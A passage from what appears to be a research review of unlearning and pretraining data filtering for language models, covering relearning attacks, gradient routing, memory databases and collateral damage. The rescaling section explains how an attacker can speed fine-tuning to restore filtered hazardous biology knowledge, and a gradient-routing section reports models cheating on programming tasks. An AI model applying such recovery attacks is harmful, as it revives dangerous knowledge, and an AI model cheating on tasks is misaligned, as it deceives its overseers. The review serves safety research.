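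Probes trained on these models' activations separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as probes trained on the unfiltered model, though they were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. After some refusal training, the token-removal model also refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. Readers of Casper's proposal had objected that a model ignorant of manipulation could not recognise a manipulative user. These results suggest a partial answer, that a model may be able to recognise that a subject is unfamiliar without understanding it.

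Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until each predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens of fine-tuning as the RMU model, the loss-masking model three times as many, and the document-filtering model one and a half times as many. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model's loss on medical text was three times the token-removal model's, but most of this difference disappeared within a couple of steps.

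Filtering has to start early. In smaller models, waiting until 40% of the way through pretraining made loss masking about ten times less effective. Filtering also depends on accurate labels. Even a small increase in the classifier's error rate weakened it considerably, and this is a greater worry for social knowledge, which lacks medicine's distinctive vocabulary. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could still work if it removed text aggressively and the model was large enough to learn everything else from what remained. They also warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

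### Training against the subject from the start

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of the filtered-out text, which is normally discarded, to train the model against the subject throughout pretraining. Like Rathi and Radford, they chose medicine as the subject. They remove the most medical documents, which make up 20% of all tokens, and set aside the most medical quarter of those. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on the remaining text, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on the documents set aside. This increases the computation by about 2%. Both kinds of training can change all the weights in DETER, whereas selective gradient masking confines unwanted knowledge to weights that the developer can later remove.

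Gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model, so it's surprising that it works here. Glarou and Jaggi compared it with six gentler alternatives and found it gave the best balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. They suggest that the ordinary training between the gradient ascent steps maintains useful predictions on other subjects.

The method depended on keeping a separate running record of recent gradients for each of the two kinds of training. Training software uses this record to decide the size and direction of the next step. When both kinds of training shared a record, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 in a small model, but by only 0.57 when the records were separate. Sharing a record also seemed to suppress medical knowledge more strongly, but nearly all of the extra effect vanished within the first few steps of an attack.

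The largest models had about 1.03 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20.6 billion in total. The table shows how much fine-tuning on PubMed each model needed before it predicted PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model. The last two columns are calculated from the size of the pretraining text and the 40,960 tokens in each fine-tuning step.

| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Share of pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning steps |
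|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | 2 or 3 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 0.0007% | about 4 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 0.001% | about 6 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 0.01% | about 51 |

Restoring the knowledge took about 20 times as much fine-tuning with DETER as with document filtering. This advantage grew with model size, from three times in the smallest models. Even so, undoing DETER took only one fine-tuning token for every 10,000 pretraining tokens, compared with one for every 200,000 for document filtering.

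DETER's advantage comes largely from applying the suppression during pretraining. In models half as large, Glarou and Jaggi also tried gradient ascent on the same medical documents after pretraining. The resulting model needed only 1.06 times as much fine-tuning as one trained with document filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for DETER. DETER's side effects were modest. At the largest size, its loss on general text was 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's, and it did slightly worse on biology questions than the model trained with document filtering.

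Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and none was larger than about a billion parameters. They continued the attack on their largest models to about 16 million tokens, well past the point in the table. On medical exam questions, the DETER model still did worse than the document-filtered one, but by the end it did no worse than the token-filtered one.

### What counts as restored

Training on 300 million tokens failed to undo EleutherAI's filter, while 100,000 were enough to undo Glarou and Jaggi's. The experiments measured different things, so these numbers don't show that EleutherAI's filter was thousands of times more durable.

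EleutherAI fixed the length of the fine-tuning attack at 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the pretraining text, and found that exam scores still hadn't caught up with the unfiltered model's. Rathi and Radford, and later Glarou and Jaggi, instead counted the tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text. That loss depends on how well a model predicts every word in a biomedical paper. Much of this is style, so a model can lower its loss by learning that papers have a methods section, report confidence intervals and call people "participants".

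Glarou and Jaggi tested their half-size models' medical knowledge at the finishing line. Before the attack, the document-filtered model's loss on medical exam questions was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's. At the finishing line, it was 1.54 higher, so the attack had restored none of the model's medical ability by this measure, even though it had fully restored it by the measure used to set the finishing line. The tiny amount of text needed to "restore" a filtered model may therefore mostly reflect how quickly it learns PubMed's writing style. For DETER, the difference on exam questions fell from 5.33 to 2.32, so fine-tuning had undone much of the suppression, but the model still knew less medicine than the document-filtered one.

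Even the two studies that measure fine-tuning to the same endpoint can't be compared directly. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that token filtering withstood almost nine times as much fine-tuning as document filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi found only about twice as much. Glarou and Jaggi used a stricter document filter, which caught 99% of medical documents and so left less for token filtering to improve on. They also applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered data, which is why RMU did better than document filtering in their study but worse in Rathi and Radford's.

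Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold slowdown describes how little medicine the model learned during pretraining, not how much training an attacker would need to teach the model medicine.

### Same outputs, different speed

DETER's results also cast doubt on the idea that slow relearning is a sign of missing knowledge. The document-filtered models were also trained without most medical text, yet they relearned medical knowledge much faster, so recovery time must depend on something besides how much a model knows. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) try to show this mathematically, then use their argument to challenge EleutherAI's results.

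They define *recovery time* as the number of updates an attacker needs to bring the model's loss down to a chosen threshold:

recovery time = smallest t for which L(θₜ) ≤ ε

Here θₜ stands for the weights after t updates, L is the loss on the attacker's data and ε is the threshold. The answer depends on the model and on the attack, including the size of the updates and which weights the attacker changes.

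Their simplest example has a single weight, a. In terms of Marrowby, let X be +1 if a stranger wears a green scarf and −1 if not, and let Y be +1 if the residents trust the stranger and −1 if they don't. In this town, Y always equals X. The model predicts:

prediction = a × X

Suppose the developer releases it with a set to 0. It predicts 0 for every stranger, so neither its weight nor its output contains any information about whom the residents trust. The mutual information, which Deeb and Roger used to define true removal, is exactly zero. Now an attacker trains it on one example. Because X and Y are equal and their squares are 1, the loss is:

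loss = ½(aX − Y)² = ½(a − 1)²

The slope of this loss at a = 0 is −1, so one update with a step size of 1 moves a to 1. The model's predictions are then perfect, so the recovery time is one step.

A slightly larger model shows that the opposite can also happen. If the prediction is a × b × X, the developer can remove all the information by setting a to 0 and b to 1, or by setting both to 0. The two resulting models contain the same information and give the same outputs, but the attacker again succeeds in one step against the first. In the second, the gradient for each weight is multiplied by the other weight, which is 0, so gradient descent never changes either weight. The second model still isn't secure, because an attacker could change b by hand.

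The order of the training data can also affect recovery time. For example, suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each number the model is trained on. If the model is trained on a secret, either +1 or −1, and then on twenty zeros, the weight ends up at about +0.012 or −0.012. The model's prediction is nearly zero either way, but the sign still reveals the secret. If the secret comes after the zeros instead, the weight ends up at +0.1 or −0.1. It holds the same information but starts relearning closer to the secret's value.

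Rosati and colleagues also tested a small language model, Pythia-160M, with an added component from which they had removed all information about the topics of news stories. When they rescaled a fixed part of this component, the median time to recover the information rose from one step to 306, while the model's initial output stayed the same. With even smaller scaling factors, the model did not recover the information within 500 steps. But an attacker who increased the step size to match would recover it just as fast as before.

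### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

A similar trick works on ordinary language models. In the attention part of each layer, the model compares tokens by multiplying a *query* from one by a *key* from another. Multiplying all the query weights by a number α and dividing all the key weights by α leaves the result unchanged:

(α × query) × (key ÷ α) = query × key

The model therefore still answers every question the same way, but it learns differently. Suppose α is 8. Changing a stored query weight by one unit now has an eighth of its former effect, so the gradient is an eighth as large and the weight moves an eighth as far. Each unit of that movement also has an eighth of its former effect, so the query weights in effect learn at 1/64 of their old speed. By the same reasoning, the key weights learn 64 times as fast. The formula doesn't show which values of α will speed up an attack, so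 an attacker has to experiment. Each attempt takes one quick pass over the weights, which needs no data or training, and then a trial run.

Rosati and colleagues applied this to EleutherAI's unfiltered model and the one trained with the strong filter. They fine-tuned both on 1,173 WMDP biology questions, four at a time, which took 293 updates, and set aside another 100 questions for testing. They did three separate runs for each model, with the questions in a different order each time.

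| Model | α | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Without rescaling (α = 1), the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, as EleutherAI would expect. Rescaling the filtered model by 8 made its training accuracy match the unfiltered model's. Rescaling the unfiltered model by 1/24 made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the hazardous biology. Rosati and colleagues conclude that EleutherAI's findings on tamper resistance are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model".

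The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Accuracy on the held-out questions is the better test of knowledge, and rescaling closed only about 60% of the original 14.7-point gap on that measure, leaving the filtered model six points behind. With only 100 questions and three runs, the true remaining gap could be larger or smaller than measured.

Rosati and colleagues also never ran the unfiltered model with α at 8. An attacker would use the best available setting on either model, so if rescaling also speeds up the unfiltered model, some or all of the filter's advantage would return. Slowing down the unfiltered model shows that the ranking can be reversed, but it isn't a realistic obstacle, because an attacker could undo the rescaling as easily as the developer applied it.

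The attack was also much shorter than EleutherAI's, at 293 updates instead of 10,000, and it used exam questions with their answers instead of scientific papers. Some of the improvement may come from the model learning how to take a multiple-choice test, a problem EleutherAI had noticed in its own experiments. Rosati and colleagues used plain gradient descent with one fixed step size, and their formula for the effect of rescaling applies only to that method. They acknowledge that other training methods need their own analysis, and they limit their conclusion to "these runs and budget".

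Even with these limits, the result shows that a comparison of recovery times can change substantially after an operation that takes almost no compute and leaves every answer the same. The 10,000-step result is still good evidence about the attacks EleutherAI tried, but nobody knows how well the filtered models would resist an equally long attack with the best rescaling. EleutherAI had invited other researchers to look for conditions in which its models are less resistant, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have replied publicly to this challenge.

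### What a guarantee would have to constrain

A developer who publishes a model's weights would like to promise that nobody can restore the missing knowledge in fewer than, say, a million updates. The examples above show that no such promise can rest only on how much information the released model contains. Even when the model contains no information about the missing knowledge, one update can be enough to restore it, so the absence of that information guarantees only that recovery takes at least one update.

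A useful guarantee would have to limit how much progress each update can make. Suppose a developer could prove that no permitted update removes more than a fraction r of the remaining loss. If the loss starts at L₀ and the attacker wants to bring it down to ε, the attack would need at least this many updates:

minimum updates = log(L₀ ÷ ε) ÷ −log(1 − r)

If r is 1%, halving the loss takes at least 69 updates. Proving a value for r is the hard part, because r depends on how strongly changes in the weights affect the model's answers, whether those changes push the answers in the direction the attacker wants, and how large a step the attacker can take before training becomes unstable. All of these can change during the attack, so measuring them once on the released model isn't enough. The limit must also hold for the fastest-learning version of the model that an attacker can reach by rescaling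 it with little compute.

Rosati and colleagues do not provide such a limit for a language model. Their main result on recovery speed instead gives conditions under which an attack is guaranteed to succeed within a given number of steps. They recommend that anyone comparing recovery times report which weights the attacker could change, the training method and how much tuning the attacker did.

They also say that filtering and unlearning can still be useful. Missing information provides some protection that rescaling can't remove. In the one-step example, the attacker had to supply a correct example of whom the residents trust. If neither the model's weights nor the attacker's text contains any information about the green scarf, even in combination, training can't reveal it. This protects a secret that few people know, and it gives some protection against the recovery of hazardous knowledge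 when good text on the subject is scarce. It gives very little protection against the recovery of knowledge about how people think and what persuades them, because anyone can supply that knowledge by training the model on novels.

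## Can a model be built so that knowledge can be taken out later?

Data filtering has two drawbacks. A developer who wants one model that knows a subject and another that doesn't has to train both from the start. The model also learns as much from each document the filter misses as it would have without a filter. Some researchers have tried to avoid both problems by letting a model train on everything while controlling where it stores the unwanted knowledge. They either reserve part of the network for a subject or keep facts in an external database. The developer can then delete the reserved part, or the database entries, without retraining.

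### Reserving part of the network

In ordinary training, any batch of text can change any weight. *Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, blocks some of these changes depending on the subject of the text, so that knowledge of an unwanted subject builds up in a chosen part of the network. After training, the developer sets the weights in that part to zero.

In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues describe a version called *selective gradient masking*. Before training, they reserve a small share of every layer as removable. In their largest model, this is one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 entries in the MLP's lookup table. All the other weights are permanent. They then sort the training text into three groups:

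| Text | Weights active while the model reads | Weights the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Removable only |
| Labelled as safe | Permanent only | Permanent only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Suppose the unwanted subject is the invented town of Marrowby. When the model trains on a page labelled as being about Marrowby, the training program calculates the gradient for every weight but updates only the removable weights. When the model trains on text labelled as safe, the program temporarily sets the removable weights to zero, so that the permanent weights learn to work without them, as they will have to after the removal. Unlabelled text, which makes up most of the total, trains the whole network in the normal way.

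The 2024 version blocked gradients earlier in the calculation, which distorted the updates to other weights. It covered only some layers, and even in those layers it let the unwanted text change some weights that the developer would keep. When Shilov and colleagues used it to train a model on Wikipedia, the model's losses at the end of training were about the same as a filtered model's after 20% of training.

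### Where mislabelled text ends up

To test how labelling mistakes affect the method, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories, each in both English and Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, so training on those stories could change any of the model's weights.

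When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model ended up knowing almost as little Spanish as a model trained with a perfect filter, and less than one whose filter had missed the same 1%. Its English was slightly worse, at about the level the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

Shilov and colleagues also measured how much Spanish the permanent weights had picked up from the unlabelled stories:

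leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens

In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled. After the removal, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. That is about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount, and this percentage is the leakage. Under data filtering, leakage would be 100%, because the model would train on unlabelled Spanish like any other text. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If that trend continues, larger models would tolerate labelling mistakes better, which may not be true of filtering.

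*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) discusses two possible reasons why knowledge from unlabelled text would end up in the removable weights. Suppose labelled pages have already taught those weights to link Marrowby with green scarves. When the model trains on an unlabelled page about the town, it already predicts the word "scarf", so little error remains for the permanent weights to learn from. The second reason is that whatever the model does learn from the page may strengthen the existing link instead of creating a new one elsewhere.

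The direct evidence for this is mixed. Shilov and colleagues turned the masking off and compared the sizes of the gradients from each language. As expected, Spanish stories changed the removable weights much more than English stories did. But the permanent weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size doesn't explain why those weights learned so little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates also matters. Ward and colleagues found no strong separation in exploratory tests, and they say they have only weak evidence that the removable part absorbs unlabelled cases. Nobody has fully explained why mislabelled text did little harm in the bilingual experiment.

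### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They used labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier and added no mistakes to them this time, but articles on medicine or chemistry still contain some biology.

They compared their method with a weak filter, which left out only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. To put the effects on a common scale, they estimated how much computing power an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss:

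penalty = 1 − (compute an ordinary model needs for the same loss ÷ compute used)

A high penalty is good for biology but bad for everything else. The last column shows how much biology text it took to return each model's biology loss to the ordinary model's level when half the fine-tuning text was biology.

| Method | Penalty on general knowledge | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on biology | Biology tokens to restore it |
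|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 6% | 38% | 99% | 92 million |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | about 95% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | about 95% | 92 million |
| RMU | not given | not given | not given | 13 million |

Shilov and colleagues give the penalty on general knowledge as 5% in one place and 6% in another. The filtered models have negative penalties because they were trained on other subjects for the steps that biology would have taken.

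Masking therefore resisted relearning about seven times as well as RMU, but no better than strict filtering. However, it kept more medicine, chemistry and earth science than strict filtering did, while removing slightly more biology.

The relearning result is more informative than the PubMed tests of filtered models, because a model trained on Wikipedia has already learned the style of its articles. The original training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and restoring the subject took about two-thirds as much. That looks much more like relearning the subject than uncovering hidden knowledge.

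Some of the forgetting was shallow. When Shilov and colleagues compared their model with filtered models that were equally good at general subjects, its biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, and only later followed the same path. They relied on loss throughout because models this small do too badly on exams such as WMDP for the scores to mean much. They expect that their model, like a filtered one, could still use biology included in its prompt.

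They repeated the Wikipedia experiment with "Military and Warfare" as the unwanted subject, and masking again gave a better balance than either filter. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to removing knowledge of human affairs, though a military article is much easier to label than a passage that reveals how people think.

Another result casts doubt on whether one training run can produce two good models. Even before the removal, the Wikipedia model was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. The reserved part was apparently too small or too isolated to learn the subject well. Shilov and colleagues enlarged it to 256 lookup entries per layer and let biology text change some shared weights. The penalty before removal fell to 30%, but the penalty after removal also fell, to 88%. A developer who wants the complete model to be good at a subject may have to accept a less thorough removal.

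### Many compartments

A developer may not know in advance which subject they will need to remove. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends gradient routing to a shared core with separate topic modules that the developer can attach or leave out.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) takes this idea much further, with a compartment for each of Wikipedia's six million articles. Each layer of the one-billion-parameter model contains 500 shared neurons that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determines which 100 neurons from the pool are active when the model trains on that article. Facts found in only one article tend to collect in its 100 neurons, because few other articles interfere with them there. Facts that appear in many articles collect in the shared neurons.

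Switching off an article's neurons removed the facts found only in that article and kept those that other articles repeated, much as retraining without the article did. In a separate experiment, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as one source. After they switched that source off, fine-tuning on part of the books restored the rest no faster than it taught the rest to a model that had never seen the books. The same fine-tuning reversed NPO unlearning within ten steps.

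This design is poorly suited to removing knowledge of people, because it preserves whatever many sources have in common. If thousands of novels show that flattery works, that lesson would be stored in the shared neurons. A developer could define all writing about people as one source, but would have to do so before training.

Deleting many small sources permanently would also be hard. Leaving a source switched off is enough when the developer runs the model, but anyone with the weights could switch it back on, so an open-weight developer would have to set the source's neurons to zero. Different articles share neurons, and each article uses 1.25% of the pool. Erasing 100 articles would zero about 72% of the pool and remove much of what the model had learned from other articles.

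### Keeping facts in a database

A *limited-memory language model* looks up facts in a database instead of storing them in its weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built the first of these models, with up to 382 million parameters. Each database entry has an entity, a relation and a value:

(Marrowby, trusted garment) → green scarf

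Zhao and colleagues built the database by having GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents, then training a smaller model on these examples. The smaller model marked the facts in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia, which produced 54.6 million entries and added lookups to the training text. For example, a sentence about whom the residents of Marrowby trust would contain a request for the town's trusted garment, followed by the answer.

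The model trains on this text with one change to the usual loss:

loss = average of −log p over all tokens except the looked-up answers

This rewards the model for outputting the right request but not for predicting "green scarf". It is the same loss masking that Rathi and Radford used, except that a database supplies the missing words. When the finished model outputs a request, the software finds the entry closest in meaning and inserts its value into the text. The developer can delete a fact by removing its entry.

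This worked well on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors. Zhao and colleagues adapted a one-billion-parameter model to use lookups and then deleted the entries for 5% of the authors. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never learned about those authors, and the model's general usefulness didn't fall.

But some facts seem to have remained in the weights. In one test, a model completes factual sentences, such as one that gives a man's name, birth year and nationality but leaves out his occupation. The 382-million-parameter model completed 58.1% correctly with its database and 38.5% without it, while an ordinary model of the same size completed 52.0% correctly. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, since "actor" is a reasonable guess for an occupation, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains.

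*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets a database entry be any short span of text that answers a question, whereas before it had to fit a fixed relation such as "trusted garment". Instead of writing out a request when it needs a fact, the model produces a special token, and the software uses the activations at that point as a *continuous query* to search for the closest match. This allowed the database to grow to 2.2 billion entries from Wikipedia and educational web pages. With only 360 million parameters, the model matched GPT-4o mini on a test of short factual questions.

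As before, deletion worked on TOFU, but some knowledge remained in the weights. When Feldman and colleagues blocked their 360-million-parameter Wikipedia model from making lookups, its accuracy at completing factual sentences was 27.4%, compared with 46.3% for an ordinary model. But on questions about obscure people and things, it scored 13.5%, close to the ordinary model's 16.2%.

### Auditing the deletions

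A deleted fact could survive in the weights or in the rest of the database. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked both, using Zhao and colleagues' 382-million-parameter model. They asked the model for each fact three times: with the database complete, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and all lookups disabled. They tested 12,228 deletions across 13 databases and six styles of question.

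With lookups disabled, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found 38.5%, but they used a different test, which may explain the gap. Raeesi and Roed had the model attempt a lookup that returned "unknown", and this may have made the model less likely to give answers that it could otherwise have produced. The model also answered only about a third to a half of the questions correctly when the database was complete. The audit shows that the model rarely states a deleted fact when asked, but it doesn't show that the fact is absent from the model's weights.

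With lookups enabled, the model still gave 0.7% to 13.6% of the deleted answers, depending on the database. Nearly all of these came from neighbouring entries. For example, after the researchers deleted the entry that named Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the software found another that named it as the seat of the country's government.

The lowest figure came from Zhao and colleagues' original database, and the highest from small databases that Raeesi and Roed filled with such near-duplicates. One of their settings may have raised the figures, because the software returned the nearest entry even when it was a poor match. A developer who deletes a fact must still find every entry from which the model could work it out, which is harder for a fact about human nature than for the name of a capital city.

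None of the main experiments in these three papers includes a relearning attack, so nobody knows how quickly fine-tuning would restore deleted facts. An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. Feldman and colleagues can add a new collection of documents to the database without training, by marking the facts and running the model over the text once, and an attacker could restore deleted facts the same way.

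### Could either design hold a skill?

You can delete a particular voter's fears or the findings of a named psychology experiment from a database, but it's hard to see how a database could hold the ability to persuade. Persuasion affects the choice and order of words throughout a text, so there is no single answer to look up. Zhao and colleagues also deliberately keep general knowledge in the model's weights. In their example, the name of Napoleon's mother belongs in the database and the fact that he had a mother in the model. By that rule, the knowledge that people respond to flattery would also stay in the model.

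Gradient routing has no such restriction, because it can store anything a developer can label. Spanish is more a skill than a list of facts. Ward and colleagues used the method to remove a habit of cheating on programming tasks. They kept an existing model's weights fixed and added two sets of new neurons, one of them removable. When a monitor detected cheating, training changed only the removable set.

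In an experiment with an eight-billion-parameter model, the monitor recognised only one of three ways to cheat, yet deleting the removable set almost eliminated all three. That doesn't prove that the removable set had absorbed the other two, since the model never adopted them during training. Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded programming sessions, labelling only a fifth of the sessions that involved cheating. After the deletion, the model didn't cheat on any of 99 tasks, even when told to, while the original model cheated on about 30% of them. Earlier work on gradient routing had used models of at most five billion parameters.

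These experiments removed a tendency that the model had picked up or strengthened in recent training. But a general model learns to persuade during pretraining, and Ward and colleagues' method leaves all the pretrained weights in place. To make persuasion removable, a developer would have to route it from the start of pretraining, using labels for text that teaches it. The developer would also need plenty of ordinary English text that doesn't teach persuasion, or the model's command of English could also end up in the removable part.

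## What happens when the subject to be forgotten gets wider?

Persuasion is a much wider subject than most unlearning experiments have tried to remove. Researchers have usually targeted a few facts, an event or a hazardous subject, though some have tried a school discipline or a skill such as programming. Even before anyone tries to reverse it, unlearning can leave knowledge from which the model can work out what was removed, and it can damage knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

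### One fact and the facts behind it

A model can lose a fact and still deduce it from others. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. If this fact is removed but the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, it can deduce that Wyatt is her child. *Deep unlearning* means removing enough of these supporting facts that the target no longer follows from the rest.

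Forgetting who Wyatt's father is would break this chain. But if the model knows that Wyatt has a sister whose father is Xavier, it can deduce Wyatt's father again. The developer has to break that chain too, and any others. In Wu and colleagues' data, removing one fact this way can require removing more than ten.

They score a method on two measures:

recall = required facts removed ÷ all required facts

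accuracy = other facts kept ÷ all other facts

The required facts are a set just large enough to block every deduction of the target. Several sets may qualify, so the score uses the one the method came closest to removing. Suppose a model stores 700 facts and the method has to remove ten of them. If it removes eight of the ten, its recall is 0.8. If it also removes 138 of the other 690, its accuracy is 0.8 as well, which would be a poor result for an attempt to remove a single fact.

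Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, and fine-tuned four models on them. They then tried to remove 55 of the family facts, one at a time, with gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods. Averaged over the 55 facts, no method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, with an accuracy of 0.77 once its recall reached 0.8, which means that removing one fact also removed nearly a quarter of the others.

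Removing only the target was easy, and gradient ascent did it with little loss of accuracy. Removing the supporting facts too caused the damage, mostly to similar facts. In the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical details but only about 60% of the family relationships. The larger models did better than the smaller ones. But all four had learned these facts by fine-tuning, which may have made the facts easier to remove than those learned in pretraining.

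A more recent method, described by Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, first searches a model for chains of supporting facts that lead to the target, including some that show up only in the model's internal activations. It discards any chain that doesn't really imply the target. Then it calculates a *minimum cut*, which is like choosing which roads to close so that nobody can drive between two towns. Of all the sets of facts whose removal would break every remaining chain, it picks the one in which the model has the least total confidence.

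They tested this on Harry Potter facts in models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, and report much deeper forgetting than from removing the targets alone, with the models still useful. The search took about 80 seconds per fact and relies on the target being a relation between two named things, such as Ron and Ginny Weasley. A generalization like "people respond to flattery" doesn't connect two named things, and a model could infer it from almost any novel it retains.

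### One event and its neighbours

An event is a slightly wider target. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) worked with four topics: the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. They listed 25 facts for each and asked about them in several ways. For Challenger, a direct question names the disaster and asks how long after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the time and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question refers only to "the disaster of January 1986".

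They also wrote questions about things the model should still know, in 16 groups that get steadily further from the topic. The closest group for the Challenger disaster covers facts about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight.

To see what a simpler test would miss, Peleg and colleagues copied the design of an earlier benchmark. This simpler test uses only direct questions about the event and checks retained knowledge with the same questions the model practised during unlearning. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 3B, with those from the simpler test in the second and fourth columns.

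| Method | Disaster facts revealed by direct questions | Disaster facts revealed by any question | Related questions used in training | New related questions | Questions about the shuttle itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 100% | 27.7% | 36.0% | 44% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 16% | 44.9% | 13.6% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 76.5% | 20.8% | 16% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 26.1% | 37.6% | 0% |

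After NPO, the model did much worse than before on new questions about related knowledge, and nearly all the facts about the disaster came back when the wording changed. The simpler test had shown most of those facts removed and related knowledge greatly improved, but the model had memorised the practice questions.

RMU did not harm the model's answers to most related questions, but the model could no longer answer anything about the shuttle because it had learned to react to the word "Challenger". The capitalised word set off the scrambling whatever the question was about, while "challenger" in lower case had no effect.

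Broad exams miss this kind of damage. Peleg and colleagues removed all four topics one after another, using a more detailed set of practice questions. Five methods left the model's MMLU score between 57.2% and 58.9%, compared with 58.0% originally, but accuracy on the closest questions fell from 44% to as low as 17% in the same runs.

The more detailed practice questions improved every method except RMU. They included near misses, such as questions about the shuttle's other flights or the ocean trench called Challenger Deep. The best method, JensUn++, trains the model to say that it can't verify the information. After the four removals, the model trained this way revealed only 3% of the forgotten facts and still answered 38.7% of the closest questions correctly. It also revealed the fewest facts after further training on the retained questions, though that is a milder attack than training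 on text about the disaster. A developer can apparently remove one event from a model's answers fairly precisely by specifying the topics closely related to it, but this gets harder as the subject gets wider.

The damage can also reach subjects unrelated to the target. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each and unlearned each set separately. They measured *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. When they used gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on passages about the other topics.

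On multiple-choice questions about the same passages, accuracy fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively. By this measure, unrelated topics were affected almost as much as the target's neighbours. Gradient ascent had no retain term here, so these results are close to a worst case. NPO and a third method caused far less damage but also had much less effect on the forgotten passages. The order was the same for every method and model.

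Su and colleagues could predict much of the damage in advance from how similar the forgotten passages were to the other passages. A developer could use this to reject a risky forget set before unlearning anything. If the forget set were ordinary writing about people, much of what the model should keep would be similar to it.

### A school discipline

WMDP's hazardous subjects are wider than a single event but still fairly specialised. Even so, unlearning them sharply reduced accuracy on neighbouring subjects. In an early version of Li and colleagues' experiments, Zephyr's accuracy on introductory virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, and the larger Yi-34B's accuracy on computer security fell from 84% to 46%.

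In an appendix to the same version, they tried to remove the whole disciplines of physics, law and economics from Zephyr. They chose these subjects because the three seemed fairly separate from the rest of the MMLU exam. The forget text came from openly licensed textbooks, from high-school to graduate level. The method, a forerunner of RMU, pushed the model's activations away from those produced by "You are an expert at [subject]" and towards those produced by "You are a novice at [subject]".

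| Discipline removed | Accuracy on it | Accuracy on a subject to keep | Whole MMLU exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 22.2% | Mathematics: 34.6% → 33.5% | 58.6% → 56.6% |
| Law | 56.7% → 22.9% | Jurisprudence: 71.3% → 32.4% | 58.6% → 50.8% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 29.0% | Econometrics: 45.6% → 36.8% | 58.6% → 56.1% |

Removing law destroyed about 84% of the model's knowledge of jurisprudence, and removing economics destroyed about 43% of its knowledge of econometrics, not counting the 25 points that guessing would earn. The whole-exam scores are harder to interpret because they include questions on the discipline that was meant to be removed.

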